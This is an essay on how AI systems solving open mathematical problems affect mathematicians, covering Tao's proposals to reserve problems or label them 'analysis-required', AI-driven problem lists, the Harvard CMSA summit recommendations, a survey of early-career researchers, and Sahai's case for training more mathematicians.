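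On 1 December theHigherGeometer (2026) wondered which well-known, easily explained conjecture was now the hardest. The suggestions were the twin prime conjecture, which "still seems pretty hard", and the Collatz conjecture. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 3, for example, gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Both problems have long been unsolved, which was also true of the Riemann hypothesis.

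A mathematician might instead look for problems that need a new theory. Epoch AI writes that even the most impressive AI results have so far applied known techniques, and that developing a theory from nothing would be a significant step for AI. But it adds that nobody can know which problems in its set need a new theory until someone studies a solution. A doctorate takes several years, so a student can't safely choose a topic just because AI failed at it last month.

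People can still be first to solve problems that nobody has given to an AI system, particularly unpublished questions of their own. They can also be first with AI's help. On 16 September Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label to its *Open Problems* page for problems that people solved by directing a model closely and would probably not have solved without it. Epoch AI had previously credited such solutions to humans, so earlier counts of human successes may be too high.

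### Tao's proposal to put problems off limits

In his talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao suggested declaring some classes of problems off limits to automated solvers. He compared this to the social pressure not to reveal how a film ends, and admitted the restriction would be hard to enforce.

Social pressure discourages spoilers because someone who gives away an ending gains almost nothing and annoys their friends. But a company that solves a famous problem gains worldwide publicity, and most of its customers are not mathematicians. People can also avoid spoilers by not reading reviews, but a mathematician who avoids reading an AI proof still loses the chance to be first.

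The proposal also needs someone to choose the problems. The person who posed a problem is an obvious candidate, but Erdős died in 1996, and the people now working on his problems want different things. Some want to solve them by hand, and others want the answers as soon as possible so they can use them.

An association could choose which problems to reserve for humans, but it would have to speak for people who never elected it. After OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that many people had mocked this sentence online, and imagined Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all his bizarre identities. Aaronson wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, but he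 stresses that the association's members speak only for themselves.

His joke is a good reply to anyone who thinks a theorem is welcome only if someone asked for it, but it doesn't rule out a narrower request. Hardy would have had no reason to refuse Ramanujan's identities, yet he might reasonably have asked Ramanujan not to solve a problem that a student was halfway through.

A public list of reserved problems could also backfire by pointing chatbot users to the problems that experts most want to keep. Dave Anderson, a mathematician at Ohio State University, calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) writes that anyone can now take a conjecture that a respected mathematician cared enough to write down, paste it into a chatbot with some encouragement and wait an hour or two.

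Companies and amateurs already have plenty of lists of open problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have the most weight in the ranking, so the companies' products now influence which problems look worth solving. Left to Solve lists 57,410 problems and invites visitors to "point your agent" at one. At one point in the autumn, 75 agents were working on 71 of them. The Conjectures.io page *Open problems* shows a bounty of $6,720 on many unsolved Erdős problems.

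The people who run these agents seem to have little reason to comply. Many are outside the profession and will never need a reference from anyone in it. They may also feel, with some justification, that an open problem belongs to anyone interested in it. According to Techno | Phil | oSoph, users of Left to Solve settled about two thousand smaller problems within weeks. By comparison, Quanta Magazine reports that 111 Erdős problems went from open to solved in the 20 months to August 2025, including some that people had solved years earlier.

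Left to Solve keeps a public "graveyard" of failed attempts with the reasons for each failure, which is something Tao has asked of the companies. A mathematician looking for a problem that is hard for AI could learn more from this than from announced successes.

Companies are easier to reach than amateurs, because there are few of them and they care about their reputations. But each has a reason to wait for the others. If OpenAI left a class of problems alone and Anthropic did not, OpenAI would give up the publicity and mathematicians would still lose the problems. OpenAI has already turned down its own advisory group's request to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models.

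A rule based on time might be more practical than one based on lists. Companies could promise, for example, not to work on the questions raised in a new preprint for a year. Nobody would have to rank or advertise problems, and Stadlmann would have had a chance to use her general propositions. But the rule would also have delayed Axiom Math's bound of 212, which developed her method considerably. It would be hard to enforce, because a company could find the proof in secret and publish it as soon as the year ended.

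### Problems that require analysis

Tao's other proposal needs less cooperation from companies. He suggested labelling some problems "analysis-required", to show that an answer counts for little without reasoning that teaches people something. An AI company could still work on such a problem, but if it produced a huge unexplained proof, mathematicians would still want an explanation.

He compared mathematicians who are given several hundred unread manuscripts to a food bank, which has to sort, store and hand out everything it accepts. A truckload of unsuitable food can take volunteers more time to handle than it is worth, so many food banks publish a list of what they need. Donors could similarly see from the label what is useful before they spend money producing it.

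The label wouldn't suit every problem. Anyone who finds an elliptic curve of rank 33 can publish it with its 33 independent points, and others can check and use it without knowing how the search worked. The question of whether ranks have an upper limit is a better candidate, because number theorists want to know what controls the rank. The prime gap problem is also a better candidate, since hardly anyone needs the number 186 for its own sake.

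If the prime gap problem had carried the label in August, Stadlmann's paper would still have lost the record, but the label would have given hiring committees and journalists a reason to look beyond the record. OpenAI's proof would also have done fairly well because its complementary conditions are an idea that others can learn from, though its long tables of coefficients would have counted for less.

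The label requires someone to decide whether an analysis teaches enough, and a company with a good writing model could supply pages of plausible explanation that take longer to assess than the proof. The label also does nothing for people who want to find the answer themselves. Alon gave up on Erdős problems because AI had started to solve them, and a promise to value his explanation would probably not have changed his mind.

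### What mathematicians and companies have adopted

As of early December, no journal, funder or AI company appears to have adopted either proposal. The most organised attempt to agree on next steps was a two-day October summit of 32 mathematicians from academia, government and industry at Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications. Its organisers published the results in Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI* (2026).

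The recommendations come from five working groups, which covered how mathematicians evaluate, produce and share research; coordinated action; open-source tools; formalization; and collaboration between academia and AI labs. The groups on coordinated action and on the labs were natural places to raise the idea of reserving problems, but no group was dedicated to it. The group on evaluating research had the subject closest to Tao's label, which would work only if referees and hiring committees changed what they reward.

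The summit's authority is limited. Thirty-two people can't bind a journal or a university, let alone a company. The Leiden declaration has far more support, but its rules on disclosure and attribution would not stop anyone from solving a problem.

So far the companies have made concessions mainly on how they publish. In October, OpenAI promised better exposition and funded workshops. These measures help people who work on a problem after AI has solved it, because they make the solution easier to build on and may pay someone to explain it, but they don't protect people who are still trying to solve the problem.

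Some smaller projects have gone a little further. Left to Solve, for example, publishes papers written for human readers, records what kind of result each proof is and who produced it, and posts the letters it has sent to authors whose work it uses. This does part of what Tao wants the analysis-required label to do, though the site still uses a proof checker to decide whether a solution counts.

### A survey of early-career mathematicians

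Students and postdocs depend most on having problems of their own, because they need results to get a job and usually learn research by producing them. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 of them. The three work in MIT's mathematics department and had first surveyed its graduate students for an open letter to the department. The 268 respondents, about 85% of them graduate students and the rest postdocs, came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States.

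The survey opened on 17 September, nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and closed on 8 October. Almost all the responses came in before OpenAI's release of 6 October. Of the 266 people who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

DeepTech overstated this in a headline about seven in ten graduate students thinking of quitting. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% would be in the 69.9%. The sample was also far from random, since the form spread through department email lists, word of mouth and conference group chats, and people upset about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey is an "informal temperature check" and not a rigorous study. Still, only a large bias could turn a small minority into 70%.

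Other answers suggest that people in this job market feel they have to use tools they dislike. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic position. DeepTech reports that more than three quarters felt less motivated to do research, and that more than half of those who used AI for research did not enjoy it. Yet about 17% of all respondents were paying $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription. Of the 181 who said how they paid for subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly themselves.

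The written answers are more useful for understanding what people can still claim. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the answers they had permission to quote. One respondent called it risky to work on publicly known conjectures, because AI might solve one after they had spent two months on it. This risk had already put them off at least two projects. Another had started to avoid any problem in the literature, but still feared that someone would hear about the respondent's own questions and give them to a model.

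That fear has some basis. One respondent's laboratory had decided to work on a problem with little help from AI, and presented its progress to a visiting graduate student. The visitor, who may have meant to help, then privately sent the head of the laboratory an AI-generated proof. A ban on automated solvers would therefore have to cover colleagues as well as companies, and mathematicians have not yet agreed on what visitors may share with a chatbot.

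These answers also provide some of the direct evidence that Tao's warning about secrecy lacked. Several respondents said they had become reluctant to share unfinished work, and one wrote that authors can no longer mention open problems or future directions in a paper. The survey can't show how common this is, but an advisor who leaves open questions out of a paper also keeps them from students elsewhere who could have worked on them.

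One respondent gives a small example of something close to intellectual contamination. They get stuck less often thanks to AI, but have missed obvious observations that it didn't suggest, because it is "hard to keep looking for a 6th" idea after finding five.

Some mathematicians were more positive, saying AI helped them understand papers faster or let them spend more time on the larger picture. One was relaxed about AI doing part of the work because "I just wanted to know". Another was relieved that publishing might matter less and hoped this would end the pressure to publish constantly. Mathematicians like these lose little when AI solves their problem, as long as they can understand the solution and still have a job.

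The most practical proposal came from a respondent whose first paper grew out of a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed. AI could probably do that calculation now, but the project taught the respondent a lot and led to a mentor who helped throughout the doctorate. The respondent therefore wants supervisors to keep giving such work to students. Supervisors can reserve problems this way without any agreement from companies, because they never have to publish the question. The student may still suffer in the job market if committees compare the resulting paper with what a competitor can produce in an afternoon.

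### The case for more mathematicians

A guest post by Sahai, titled *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, appeared on Tao's blog on 24 September. Tao gave feedback on it, but Sahai says that the ideas are entirely his own and that GPT-6 Astra was "instrumental" in drafting it.

Sahai begins with fellow undergraduates who gave up on research because the best students learned faster than they did. He argues that mathematicians would be abdicating a responsibility if they collectively gave up because AI is faster. He imagines research groups that each spend a term or a year trying to understand one set of AI ideas, with help from AI. As important ideas pile up, the world would need many more such groups.

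Sahai's main example is a fusion power plant that an AI system has designed on principles nobody had thought of. It would produce one terawatt, roughly a quarter of the world's electricity use. Before anyone builds it, Sahai wants communities of people to understand why it should work and what happens when it fails. A mathematical guarantee of safety isn't enough, because a theorem applies only to a model of the plant, and someone has to judge whether that model fits the real plant. He calls the people who could do this a "deployable intellectual reserve".

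One could reply that AI will also be better at checking the model. Sahai accepts that human involvement doesn't automatically improve a technical decision, but argues that people should not base decisions of enormous consequence on reasons that no human community understands. His argument therefore depends on the value of human control, and someone who cares only about whether the plant is safe could accept all his facts and still reject his conclusion.

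He also considers whether AI will make each mathematician so productive that the world needs fewer of them. He replies that people need time to understand things deeply, which limits how much each of them can do. This is convincing if society insists that humans understand every major result, but the present number of mathematicians might be enough if society is content with their understanding a few.

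The mathematician Po-Shen Loh reached a similar conclusion on the same blog a few days earlier. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026), he argues that there won't be enough people for all the jobs that need doing, in mathematics or any other industry.

Neither forecast fits easily with what young mathematicians expect. Needing more people does not guarantee money for their salaries, and one survey respondent worried about administrators who compare $2,000 of AI use with $40,000 a year for a postdoc. Sahai's reserve would also need training. If people learn to understand difficult ideas by struggling with problems, as he believes, universities would have to keep giving students problems that AI can already solve, and pay them for the years it takes.
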